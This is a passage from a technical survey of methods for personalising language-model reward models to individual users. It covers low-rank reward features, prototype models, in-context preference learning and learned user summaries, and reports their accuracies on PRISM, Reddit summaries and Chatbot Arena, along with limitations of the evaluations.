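$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j (1 - p_j)\,d_j, \qquad p_j = \sigma(w^\top d_j)$$

Each comparison moves the user's weights towards its feature difference, and moves them further when the model assigns the user's choice a lower probability. With no comparisons, the weights are zero and every prediction is 50%. A new user would then get worse predictions than from a model trained on all users' pooled data, which is a good reason to start from what other users have in common.

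### Learning the features

The features are harder to learn than the weights. Training must fit both at once to the seen users' comparisons, and the loss is no longer convex because the model multiplies the unknown features by the unknown weights.

PReF, introduced in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), starts with a table of users' recorded choices. It uses singular value decomposition to find two thin tables whose product best approximates the original. These tables give starting values for the weights and features, which PReF then refines by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on the weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random values instead, results varied much more between runs, especially for new users.

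This initialisation requires many people to judge the same pairs. In PRISM, participants held their own conversations, so their prompts don't overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues used language models playing different users to add labels until each prompt had 50, so their PRISM results mostly concern simulated preferences.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could skip this step and reuse the features of an ordinary reward model. They refitted the last layer of a pooled reward model to each new user, and the result was no more accurate than the pooled model. Pooled training does little to preserve a feature that half the users like and half dislike, because the best shared weight on it is zero. Features for personalisation therefore have to be learned from data that record who made each choice.

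The right number of features depends on the data. With 40 comparisons per user on the augmented PRISM data, PReF gained little from using more than six features. Barreto and colleagues simulated users with 13 separate tastes and needed at least 32 learned features to keep accuracy almost the same regardless of how much the users differed.

### Features without fixed meanings

It is tempting to read the learned features as a list of what people care about. But a developer can replace them with mixtures of themselves without changing any prediction. In the example, let the new features be detail plus warmth and detail minus warmth. A user with weights of 1 and 0.5 on the old features gets weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the new ones, and every reward stays the same:

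$$0.75\,(\text{detail} + \text{warmth}) + 0.25\,(\text{detail} - \text{warmth}) = \text{detail} + 0.5\,\text{warmth}$$

In general, for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$w^\top \phi = (R^{-\top} w)^\top (R\,\phi)$$

so no amount of comparison data can favour $\phi$ over $R\phi$. The penalty on $\|w\|^2$ rules out some replacements, because stretching a feature shrinks its weight. It doesn't rule out rotations, which leave the length of $w$ unchanged. (Dividing both new features by $\sqrt{2}$ makes the example a rotation.)

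Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, point out that a suitable $R$ can make a feature appear as similar or dissimilar to a named concept as one likes. The data can identify only each user's whole reward function and the space that the features span.

A developer who wants readable axes has to add a rule for choosing them. Shenfeld and colleagues used principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, and had GPT-4 name each one from its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The names included "Informal vs. Formal", close to the traits they had built into their simulated users. This rule makes the axes unique, but they depend on the dataset, so a different population could produce different axes from equally good features. Developers could also add hand-made features for agreed qualities such as safety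 or factuality, as Barreto and colleagues suggest.

### Non-negative weights in LoRe

LoRe, the method of Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Every user's reward is then an average of the $K$ features, each of which is itself a complete reward function. The constraint also regularises the fit. On the five comparisons above, it gives weights of 0.76 and 0.24 without any penalty. It also narrowly misranks the third comparison, because weights that can't grow leave the model unsure about all the pairs, and the others then pull it too far towards detail. (LoRe can reduce this problem by learning features on a larger scale.)

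Requiring each user's weights to be nonnegative and sum to one limits how the features can be mixed, since most replacements would make some user's weights negative, but it doesn't make the features unique. For example, if there are two features and every user's weight on the first is between 0.25 and 0.75, the developer can replace them with two mixtures that give the first feature weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Every user still has valid weights on the new features.

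The main drawback of requiring non-negative weights is that one feature can't represent opposite tastes. If some users like warmth and others dislike it, a model with signed weights needs only one feature, weighted positively for the first group and negatively for the second. With non-negative weights, all users must rank responses by that feature in the same order, so LoRe needs a second feature that rewards coldness. In a simulation by Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe was 50.9% accurate with one feature and 88.8% with two, while a model with signed weights reached 89.0% with one. The limitation is modest if the developer knows about it, because $K+1$ features with non-negative weights can replace $K$ features with signed weights, provided they are extreme enough for every user to lie between them.

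Bose and colleagues computed the features as a linear function of embeddings from an existing reward model, which they left unchanged. They tested LoRe on simulated users from PersonalLLM and on 40 real annotators of Reddit summaries, half of them seen and half unseen. These are the accuracies on unseen users:

| Users | Comparisons per new user | Pooled | VPL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, most diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
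| Simulated, most similar | 9 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| Real, 100 training comparisons per seen user | 50 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 66.2% |
| Real, 150 training comparisons per seen user | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 66.7% |

PersonalLLM's simulated users suit LoRe, as they suited VRF, because LoRe's user weights, like theirs, are non-negative and sum to one. With real annotators, LoRe's lead over pooled training fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each user seen in training supplied 50% more comparisons, so part of the larger lead probably arose because the pooled model had too little data. LoRe's published accuracies on PRISM are invalid because a formatting error in the data preparation inflated them.

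### Prototypes in PAL

*PAL* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) uses the same constraint but places users among $K$ prototypes, which are learned examples of what a person might want. In one version, PAL-A, each user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes, and a response gets a higher reward the closer it lies to that point. This comes from the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. It suits preferences that peak at an intermediate value, such as wanting an answer of about 300 words.

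The distance looks like a departure from the low-rank form but is close to it. Let $f(y)$ be the position of a response, $f(p_k)$ that of a prototype, and suppose $f$ is linear. Then the reward is

$$-\Big\|f(y) - \sum_k w_k f(p_k)\Big\|^2 = -\|f(y)\|^2 + 2\sum_k w_k\, f(y)^\top f(p_k) - \text{constant}$$

The first term is the same for all users, the second is a weighted sum of shared features, and the constant cancels in any comparison. The other version, PAL-B, drops the distance and uses a weighted sum directly, with prototypes that depend on the prompt.

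Chen and colleagues tested PAL-B on Reddit summaries with simulated preferences, in which a majority preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. With ten comparisons per unseen user, PAL-B was 91.6% accurate, against 55.4% for pooled DPO and 55.3% for P-DPO. P-DPO can't adapt to unseen users, so the gap reflects the benefit of adapting to them more than the benefit of using prototypes. On seen users, to whom P-DPO can adapt, PAL-B was only slightly more accurate, at 92.8% against 91.0%.

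Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on real people's choices between AI-generated images, where it was 2.5 points more accurate than the best earlier model. But PAL could beat that model even with a single prototype, so the gain didn't depend on personalisation. They suspect that such datasets contain little disagreement because annotators follow strict instructions about what to prefer.

PAL cannot describe a new user whose preferences lie outside the region between its prototypes. If the prototypes represent preferences for 200 and 400 words, no weights can describe someone who wants 100. Chen and colleagues suggest adding prototypes as new users arrive.

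### Choosing the questions in PReF

PReF allows weights of either sign and chooses each question in the light of the user's earlier answers. It measures what the answers so far have established with the matrix

$$H = \sum_j \sigma'(w^\top d_j)\,d_j d_j^\top + \lambda I$$

$H$ is the curvature of the logistic regression loss. In a direction where $H$ is large, changing the weights noticeably worsens the fit, so the data determine the weights closely in that direction. PReF has the user compare the pair whose feature difference $d$ has the largest $d^\top H^{-1} d$. For a given length of $d$, this value is largest in the direction where $H$ is smallest.

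With the five comparisons above and $\lambda = 1$, that direction has components of 0.82 for detail and 0.57 for warmth. Three of the five pairs traded one quality against the other, so they are most informative about how the user balances the two. A pair in which one response has more of both would help measure how strongly the user cares about either. PReF can steer a language model to write two responses with roughly the desired features, so it doesn't need to find such a pair in a dataset. In simulation, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

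Shenfeld and colleagues simulated 84 users, each with two traits such as a liking for concise or formal answers. A language model judged how often each user would prefer the personalised response to one from the original model:

| Comparisons per new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

VPL did as well as PReF with five comparisons but stopped improving after ten. PReF's logistic regression keeps using new answers, while VPL's encoder can use them only to the extent that it was trained to.

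They also tested the method on 28 volunteers, using features learned from the simulated users. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons to fit their weights, then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o response and a version personalised to them. The volunteers chose the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is rare evidence that real people prefer the text such a method produces, but it doesn't isolate the value of personal weights, because nobody saw responses adapted to the average user or to another volunteer. If most volunteers liked more concise answers than GPT-4o's default, for example, they could also have preferred responses produced with one shared set of weights.

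### More annotators or more comparisons from each

A developer with a fixed budget for training data has to decide how many people to ask and how much to ask of each. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that bears on this choice. Suppose $N$ annotators make $n$ comparisons each. For a given model whose loss lies between 0 and 1, the average loss on this data differs from the true average over the population by at most

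$$\frac{1}{3N}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,N\left(\frac{A}{n} + B\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $A$ is the variance of the loss between one person's comparisons, averaged over people, and $B$ is the variance of the average loss between people. More comparisons per person reduce the effect of $A$ but leave $B$ untouched, while more people reduce both.

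With $A = 0.04$, $B = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 comparisons in total, the bound is 0.043 if 100 people make 100 comparisons each, 0.011 if 1,000 people make ten each, and 0.006 if 10,000 people make one each. Unlimited comparisons from the same 100 people would lower the bound only to 0.042.

The bound can sensibly be read as a reason to recruit widely, provided each person supplies enough comparisons to estimate their weights. Taken literally, it favours a single comparison per person, but it limits only the gap between the measured loss and the true one, not how low a personalised model can bring the loss. With one binary comparison per person, the data can't separate people who disagree from people who are indifferent, as the analysis of EM-DPO showed, and no comparisons are left for testing a user's fitted weights.

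Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give a sample-complexity result for the policy that a developer trains on a user's fitted reward. Its shortfall in expected reward is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{Nn} + \frac{K}{n}}$$

where $C$ measures the complexity of the reward model that all users' data train together. Everyone shares the cost of learning the features, while each user pays separately for $K$ weights. Halving the shortfall takes about four times as many comparisons. The result assumes that users' weights vary enough to reveal every feature, and that the comparisons cover the kinds of response the policy should give.

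For PAL-A with a linear map, Chen and colleagues prove that the excess loss on an unseen user with $n$ comparisons is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}$$

where $D$ is the dimension of the response embeddings. The second term means that a new user needs a number of comparisons proportional to $K$ rather than $D$, which might be five instead of thousands. But the first term is small only when there are many more than $D^2$ seen users. With 4,096-dimensional embeddings, as in LoRe, that is about 17 million people. Real methods work with far fewer, so the bound explains the form of the saving better than its size.

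Barreto and colleagues tested their low-rank method, the Reward Feature Model, on simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model learned its features without access to these properties. Accuracy on 500 unseen users rose with the number of training annotators, as the theory predicts, and was about 70% after ten comparisons per user. A nonlinear architecture proposed by Park and colleagues did poorly on the same ten comparisons, probably because it had too many parameters to fit.

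These users are an unusually hard case for pooled training. When each property is equally likely to be liked or disliked, every user has an equally common opposite, so no single reward can exceed 50% accuracy across them. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as the users and held out each in turn as the new user. They first removed the pairs on which the reward models largely agreed. With 50 comparisons, the Reward Feature Model matched or beat pooled training in most cases.

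### Borrowing from similar users in CoPL

Logistic regression estimates a new user's weights only from their own comparisons, although the weights of seen users show which combinations are common. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses this information. It builds a graph that links each user to the responses they chose and, with a different type of link, to those they rejected. A neural network passes information along the links, so two users can influence each other's vectors even if they never judged the same pair, provided a chain of other users connects them. The predicted reward is the product $w^\top \phi$ of a user's vector and a response's vector.

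For a new user, CoPL finds the seen users who chose at least one of the same responses and averages their vectors. The weight on seen user $u$ is proportional to

$$\left(\prod_j \sigma\big(w_u^\top d_j\big)\right)^{1/\kappa}$$

The product is the probability of the new user's choices if they had user $u$'s tastes, and $\kappa$ controls how heavily the average weights the best matches. With $\kappa = 1$, this is the E-step of EM-DPO, treating each matching seen user as a separate, equally common type. Computing the average takes no gradient steps, and in a test with four simulated types it was more accurate than fitting the vector by optimisation (61.6% against 59.2%).

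The graph can't score a response that nobody has judged. Choi and colleagues therefore train a language model as the final reward model, and use the user's vector to select which of several small sets of extra parameters it applies. They simulated 10,000 training users with the types from VPL's experiments, but kept the pairs on which types agree. These are the accuracies for 100 unseen users with Gemma-2B:

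| Data | Comparisons per new user | Pooled | VPL | CoPL | Separate model per true type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 8 | 62.8% | 60.8% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| Four types | 16 | 55.7% | 54.0% | 61.6% | 61.3% |

CoPL came close to the models that were given each user's type, so identifying the user was no longer the main obstacle. For responses already in the graph, the graph network predicted 85% of seen users' further choices with two user types and 90% with four. The language model, which had to score new text, predicted only about 63%. Choi and colleagues suggest that small language models miss subtle differences between responses.

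CoPL depends on overlap between users even more than PReF does. Its simulated users all judged pairs from one pool of about 26,000, so each pair received roughly three to six judgements. In ordinary chatbot use, most responses have only one reader, so the graph would split into unconnected pieces.

### A learned starting point in Meta Reward Modeling

Meta Reward Modeling, from Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, needs no overlap. It gives every user the same starting weights $w_0$ and adapts them with a gradient step on the loss $\mathcal{L}_u$ over the user's own comparisons:

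$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_u(w_0)$$

Training splits each seen user's data in two, takes this step on the smaller part and measures the loss on the rest. It then adjusts both $w_0$ and the features to reduce that loss, so $w_0$ becomes a good starting point for a small step and may differ from the average user's weights. A user with no comparisons keeps $w_0$, which is more useful than starting from zero weights, since those would predict 50% for every comparison.

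The training objective also puts more weight on users whose loss remains high after adaptation, so that the features don't serve only people who are easy to predict.

Cai and colleagues used real people's choices throughout. Each unseen user supplied either half of their PRISM conversations (about three) or 50 comparisons of Reddit summaries. All three methods in the table use embeddings from the same reward model.

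| Method | PRISM | Summaries, 100 training comparisons per seen user | Summaries, 150 training comparisons per seen user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |

Meta Reward Modeling was the most accurate, but it beat pooled training by only 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 to 1.3 points on the summaries. The pooled model in this comparison also beat the 66.2% and 66.7% that Bose and colleagues reported for LoRe on summaries, so careful training of the baseline can evidently matter more than personalisation.

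When Cai and colleagues fitted each user's weights independently, without the learned starting point, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below that of pooled training. With so little data per person, the weights fit noise, as they did in the five-comparison example with a weak penalty.

Meta Reward Modeling reached 37.9% accuracy on the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst, compared with 36.1% for the version without the learned start on its own worst tenth. Selecting the lowest scores can bring the average below 50% even if the model doesn't have these users' preferences backwards. If the true accuracy were 65% for every user and each had ten test pairs, the lowest tenth would average about 37% by chance.

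One gradient step may not move the weights far from $w_0$, so part of the small gain could come from a better shared reward rather than from adaptation. Scoring unseen users with the shared weights alone would test this. Eldagla and colleagues included this check for their own low-rank model and found no reliable benefit from personal weights on PRISM.

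## Language models that infer a user's preferences from examples or a written summary

The methods so far describe each user with a type or a list of numbers, which a model has to learn to interpret. A language model can already use ordinary text, so a developer can instead prompt it with the user's past comparisons or a written summary of the preferences they suggest. Doing this without any training helps a little. The methods below train the model to use the examples, train it to write more useful summaries, or check each summary against the user's own choices.

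### Learning from examples in the prompt

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, train a policy by a method they call few-shot preference optimisation. Training uses context and target sets, as in NP-DPO, but FSPO has no encoder and no user vector. The context set goes into the prompt as text, followed by the new prompt. If $x_C$ stands for all of this text, the policy minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right], \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x_C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x_C)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x_C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x_C)}$$

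This loss is IPO, a variant of DPO. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap $h$ on a recorded choice grows, whereas the IPO loss is lowest at a fixed gap, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. IPO suits simulated users because their choices contain little noise, so DPO would keep widening the gap, but the two losses gave similar results.

In an optional step, the policy writes a description of the user before it responds. To train this step, Singh and colleagues sample several descriptions and treat the one closest in meaning to the user's true description as preferred. This requires users whose true descriptions are known, which is easy to arrange only when the users are simulated.

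### Building the synthetic users

Singh and colleagues generated more than a million comparisons in three domains. In one, users want reviews of films and books that are positive or negative, and short or long. In another, they want explanations that suit their education. The largest domain, Roleplay, has 1,500 users who ask for everyday advice. Its construction has four main steps:

1. A language model writes short personas based on age, gender and location, along with questions that such people might ask.
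2. For each question, a model lists several viewpoints and writes a response from each. Viewpoints on learning to cook, for example, might include watching videos, using a recipe book and taking a class.
3. When a persona is too vague to settle a choice between two responses, a model picks one at random and adds a detail to the persona that explains the choice.
4. A model labels the user's pairs according to the finished persona. It sees each pair in both orders, and Singh and colleagues discard the pair if the answer changes.

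The viewpoints make the responses more diverse, so choices between them reveal more about the user. Sampling from one model at a high temperature, the usual way to get variety, produced responses with an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical. Viewpoints lowered this to 0.78, and combining viewpoints with several models lowered it to 0.71.

The third step makes each user's choices consistent. If a persona doesn't mention diet, the labelling model might prefer a vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. The context set would then not help predict the user's other choices, and the policy would learn to ignore it. Singh and colleagues measured consistency by the entropy of repeated labels for the same persona and pair, which fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. If every pair had the same entropy, the more common label's share would have risen from 66% to 97%.

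Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, so that what the policy learned from one user would help with others. They don't report policies trained without these measures, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The win rate on Roleplay fell from 82.6% to 70.1% when they used a tenth of the comparisons, and to 65.7% when they used one comparison in the context set instead of eight.

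### Results with synthetic and real users

The policy was Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. For each unseen user, GPT-4o compared its responses with the original model's, using the user's true description. These are the win rates on Roleplay:

| Method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| Examples in the prompt, trained to imitate preferred responses | 62.8% |
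| VPL | 67.3% |
| Pooled IPO | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with an inferred description | 90.3% |
| Original model given the true description | 90.9% |

Pooled training accounts for much of the improvement over the original model, since a model trained this way wins 72.4% of the time with no information about the user. FSPO raises the win rate by ten points. Having the model write a description of the user first raises it by almost eight more, nearly matching the model that received the true description.

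Singh and colleagues tested FSPO with 50 real people, recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, and spread evenly across genders and continents. Each participant first supplied a context set by choosing between pairs of responses. For 11 further questions, they then chose between an FSPO response and a baseline response without knowing which was which. Participants preferred FSPO to the original model 68% of the time, and to a model trained to imitate responses from the synthetic data 72% of the time. The compared responses had similar lengths and formatting and offered the same number of viewpoints, so these features can't explain the result.

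This is good evidence that training on synthetic users can produce responses that real people like. It is weaker evidence for personalisation, because participants never compared FSPO's responses with those from pooled IPO or with responses adapted to someone else. In the synthetic test, pooled IPO alone beat the original model by a similar margin. The reported significance test treats all judgements as independent, although each person made 11 of them. The questions covered topics such as hobbies and travel rather than contested values.

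Singh and colleagues also report that FSPO predicted 82.8% of choices on PRISM, compared with 61.7% for pooled IPO. Other methods have gained only a few points on PRISM, so this result needs replication. Overlap between the context set and the test pairs could explain the larger gain. PRISM participants rated several responses to the same prompt, so different pairs can contain the same response. A context set that includes one pair may therefore reveal the answer to another.

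### What a simple model can infer from choices in its prompt

FSPO relies on in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse a simple case mathematically. Each user's reward is $w^\top \phi$, as in low-rank reward models, but the features $\phi$ are known. The model is a transformer reduced to a single layer of linear attention. If $d_j$ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's in the $j$th of $n$ comparisons, and $d$ is the feature difference between two new responses, the model predicts that the user will choose the first with probability

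$$\sigma\left(\bar d^{\,\top} U d\right), \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d_j$$

Training fits the matrix $U$, which is shared by all users. The model's only information about a user is the average difference $\bar d$, so it can predict correctly for everyone only if $U$ converts each user's average into that user's weights.

Inferring a user's weights from the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and the two responses in a pair always differ by one unit in each. A user with weights of 0.4 and 0.2 has an average difference (chosen minus rejected) of about (0.20, 0.10). A user with weights of 4 and 2 has the same relative tastes but chooses much more consistently, and has an average of about (0.88, 0.12). These averages point in different directions even though the weight vectors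 don't, so no invertible matrix can correct both. Sun and colleagues prove that for some populations, the model gets some users' choice probabilities wrong however many comparisons it receives.

The claim that adapting from binary choices alone is fundamentally impossible overstates the theorem, which covers only the paper's one-layer model. Logistic regression would recover both users' weights from enough of the same choices. A full language model has many layers and isn't limited to a simple average.

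The proposed remedy is to record how long each choice takes, as Echenique and colleagues also suggest. Under the same kind of decision model, with a reward gap of $\Delta$ and suitable units of time, the average choice (counting $y_1$ as +1 and $y_2$ as −1) and the average response time are

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{choice}] = \tanh\frac{\Delta}{2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{time}] = \frac{1}{2\Delta}\tanh\frac{\Delta}{2}$$

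Dividing the average choice by twice the average time gives exactly $\Delta$. For example, $\Delta = 2$ produces an average choice of 0.76 and an average time of 0.19. Because this ratio is linear in the user's weights, a single matrix $U$ now works for everyone.

The result needs averages over $K$ people with the same tastes who answer the same questions. Sun and colleagues bound the expected squared error by a term of order

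$$\frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{NK}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons from the new type of user and $N$ is the number in each training prompt. For a single new user $K$ is 1, so the bound stays large however many questions that person answers. The theory therefore covers a new group of like-minded people better than a new individual.

In a simulation by Sun and colleagues with GPT-2, including response times raised accuracy on a new type of user from 69.4% to 87.5%, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% on types like those in training. They also used data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, with each participant's own ratings of the foods as the features. With 16 examples in the prompt, including response times raised accuracy on held-out participants from 63.1% to 70.5%. Neither test involved choosing between texts, where reading time would also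 affect response times.

### Training the summary and the reward model together

A developer can shorten the prompt by replacing the examples with a summary, but an untrained language model may not know what to include. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, judge a summary by how well it predicts the user's other choices. Their method, PLUS, has a summariser that turns the user's history $C$ into a short text $s$, and a reward model that receives $s$ with each response. Both minimise

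$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w;s) - r(x,y_l;s)\big)\Big]$$

The reward model learns by gradient descent. Gradients don't pass through the summariser's choice of words, so the summariser learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward for each finished summary is the log-probability that the reward model assigns to the user's choice. Suppose a user likes cats and next chooses a fact about cats over one about dogs. Given a summary about the user's taste for short answers, the reward model might score the cat fact 0.2 higher, which gives a log-probability of −0.60. Given a summary that mentions cats, it might score the cat fact 3 higher, which gives −0.05, so training makes such summaries more likely.

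*RLPF* (2024), an earlier method for summarising users' activities, also rewards summaries that lead to successful predictions, but it keeps the predicting model fixed. PLUS alternates between updating the summariser and the reward model, so each adapts to the other. The table shows accuracy with a half-billion-parameter reward model on the UltraFeedback data, where simulated users care about different qualities.

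| Information about the user | Two qualities | Four qualities |
|---|---|---|
| None (pooled) | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| VPL's vector | 58.4% | 54.2% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| Summary from an untrained summariser | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| PLUS summary | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| True preferences in the prompt | 69.1% | 70.6% |

With two qualities, the summaries are as useful as the user's true preferences, but with four they fall more than eight points short. Summaries by GPT-4o, a far stronger model than the three-billion-parameter summariser, reached only 59.3% and 60.8%, even with a larger reward model trained to use them. Training the summariser for prediction therefore mattered more than its general ability, at least with two qualities.

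PLUS doesn't need rejected responses in the user's history. When the history contained only prompts and preferred responses, accuracy with two qualities fell by only about a point, to 68.3%. Such a history is closer to what ordinary chatbot use produces, though users don't always like the one response they get.

On PRISM, PLUS predicted 62.9% of known users' choices in new conversations, versus 59.8% for pooled training, but did poorly on unseen users. Nam and colleagues warn that training two models against each other can be unstable and sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

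### Checking personas against the user's choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* describes a way to write summaries without training a model. It splits a user's comparisons into a training part and a validation part, then works in three steps:

1. A language model guesses which response the user chose in each training comparison and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to wrong guesses. It repeats this ten times on random subsets and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict the validation choices.
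2. The model writes a persona based on the surviving explanations.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the method searches in the same way for the past comparisons that work best as examples.

The final prompt contains the persona and these examples. Each user's prompt is thus optimised for accuracy on that user's validation choices and evaluated on choices that were not used to write it.

The check guards against explanations that sound plausible but don't predict the user's choices. It is weak for most users because they have only 5 to 15 comparisons. Suppose ten useless candidates are tested on four validation choices, and each has a 55% chance of predicting any given choice correctly. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one candidate gets all four right is 62%.

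The examples were also more useful than the personas. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. Its accuracy was 56.7% with no user information, 53.7% with the persona, and 62.0% with the examples. Adding the persona to the examples made no difference. The persona helped more with an 8-billion-parameter model, raising accuracy from 53.7% to 59.2% when the instructions for writing it came from the larger model.

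### A new rubric for each question

A fixed persona can't capture tastes that change with the topic. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that writes a new analysis for every prompt. The model uses three of the user's past choices to infer a persona and a list of weighted criteria for the current situation, then scores each response by those criteria. For one user who asked for music recommendations, it gave creativity a weight of 10 out of 100. When the same user asked about moral responsibility, it left out creativity and gave philosophical engagement a weight of 15.

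Training begins with imitation of analyses written by OpenAI's o3 model. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{process}} + R_{\text{outcome}}$$

The outcome reward is 1 if the response the user chose gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. For the process reward, another language model rates from 0 to 1 how well the analysis covers the user's stated preferences, or the preferences a model inferred if the user stated none. The last stage uses harder pairs and only the outcome reward.

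The 8-billion-parameter version was 72.7% accurate on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for a pooled reward model. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 59.8% with one past choice to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, but did not improve with a fourth.

Because each analysis is randomly sampled, Zhang and colleagues can generate several analyses and average their scores. They also include scores based on the preferences of similar users, whom they find by clustering. Using sixteen analyses for the user and eight for similar users raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena to 75.9%. Using thirty-two for the user alone reached 75.6%, so the main benefit of including similar users is less computation. Using only similar users lowered accuracy to 66.9%.

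Zhang and colleagues also used the scores to train a policy of the same size. Three language models rated how well its responses suited each user, and the average rating rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5. A 70-billion-parameter model without this training scored 3.16.

### Text or vectors

The most obvious advantage of a written summary is that users can read it and could correct it, whereas nobody can tell which of VPL's 512 numbers is wrong by looking at them. Nam and colleagues propose letting users edit their summaries but didn't test whether users would do so or whether the edits would improve responses.

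A readable summary can still be inaccurate. SynthesizeMe used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether personas matched what PRISM participants had said they wanted from a chatbot. Personas written by the 70-billion-parameter model matched the right person 56% of the time and a randomly chosen person 46% to 47% of the time, so many of them were apparently vague enough to fit almost anyone.

A summary can also turn a few choices into a broader preference that the user doesn't have. In an example that Singh and colleagues present as a good match, the simulated user was a travel blogger who loved spontaneous adventures and valued financial security. The inferred description left out the travel and called her a nature lover who cared more about sustainability than material wealth. Asked for volunteering ideas, the model suggested community gardens and wildlife conservation. Untrained summarisers make similar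 mistakes. In the test with cats and dogs, one described a user as preferring short, factual statements, although the user's choices depended only on the animal. A vector can contain the same kinds of error, but the errors are harder to see.

The risk of stereotypes is greatest when a language model also invents the users. FSPO's personas begin with age, gender and location, so the labelling model may fill gaps with assumptions about elderly women, for example. Singh and colleagues argue that adding randomly chosen preferences reduces this problem, but they support this with sample personas rather than a measurement. For real users, demographic details seem to be a poor substitute for past choices. In the SynthesizeMe tests on PRISM, adding demographic details left the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy at about 54%, while adding examples of the user's choices raised it to 58%.

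Text summaries seem to generalise better to new subjects. Nam and colleagues trained models on users who preferred cats or dogs, then tested them on users who preferred birds or rabbits. All three methods were nearly perfect on cats and dogs, but on the new animals PLUS was 94% accurate, compared with 73% for putting past comparisons in the prompt and 45% for VPL. PLUS's summariser can name an animal that never appeared in training, while VPL's encoder learned only to separate the two it had seen.

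Text about a user can also improve predictions from models that the developer can't retrain. When Nam and colleagues gave PLUS summaries to GPT-4o, its accuracy in predicting unseen PRISM users' choices rose from 65.9% to 72.1%. The same summaries made no difference to GPT-4.1, which was already 74.4% accurate. Prompts from SynthesizeMe improved accuracy in 12 of 14 tests on models from other families, and the two exceptions were recent Gemini models on Chatbot Arena.

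There is less evidence on whether summaries improve what a model writes. GPT-4o's responses written with a PLUS summary beat its default responses 72% of the time, but they were scored by a reward model based on users' survey answers, not by the users. A reward model of this kind predicted people's actual choices only 62.6% of the time. Some responses also applied the summary clumsily. When one user asked why people like cats, GPT-4o replied that a cat's autonomy might resonate with the user's "appreciation for independence".

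Vectors take less compute to use than examples or written summaries. With responses of about 250 words, FSPO's eight comparisons add some 4,000 words to every prompt, while NP-DPO needs only its stored user vector. A summary of a few sentences adds much less text than the comparisons, and a developer can save it for later prompts. But writing it may take many calls to a language model. For a user with 15 comparisons, SynthesizeMe's twenty trials could take up to about 300. P-GenRM can't reuse its analysis, because it writes a new one for each prompt. On eight high-end GPUs, it took 14 minutes to score the Chatbot Arena test set with one analysis per prompt and 23 minutes with the full set of 24.

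## Adapting responses at inference by reranking, guided decoding and combining models

A developer who has inferred a user's reward can use it to change what a language model writes without retraining it for that user. The simplest way is to generate several responses and return the one with the highest reward. The developer can also adjust the probability of each word as the model writes, or combine several models that each suit a different preference. These methods all approximate the same ideal policy.

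### The ideal policy as a product

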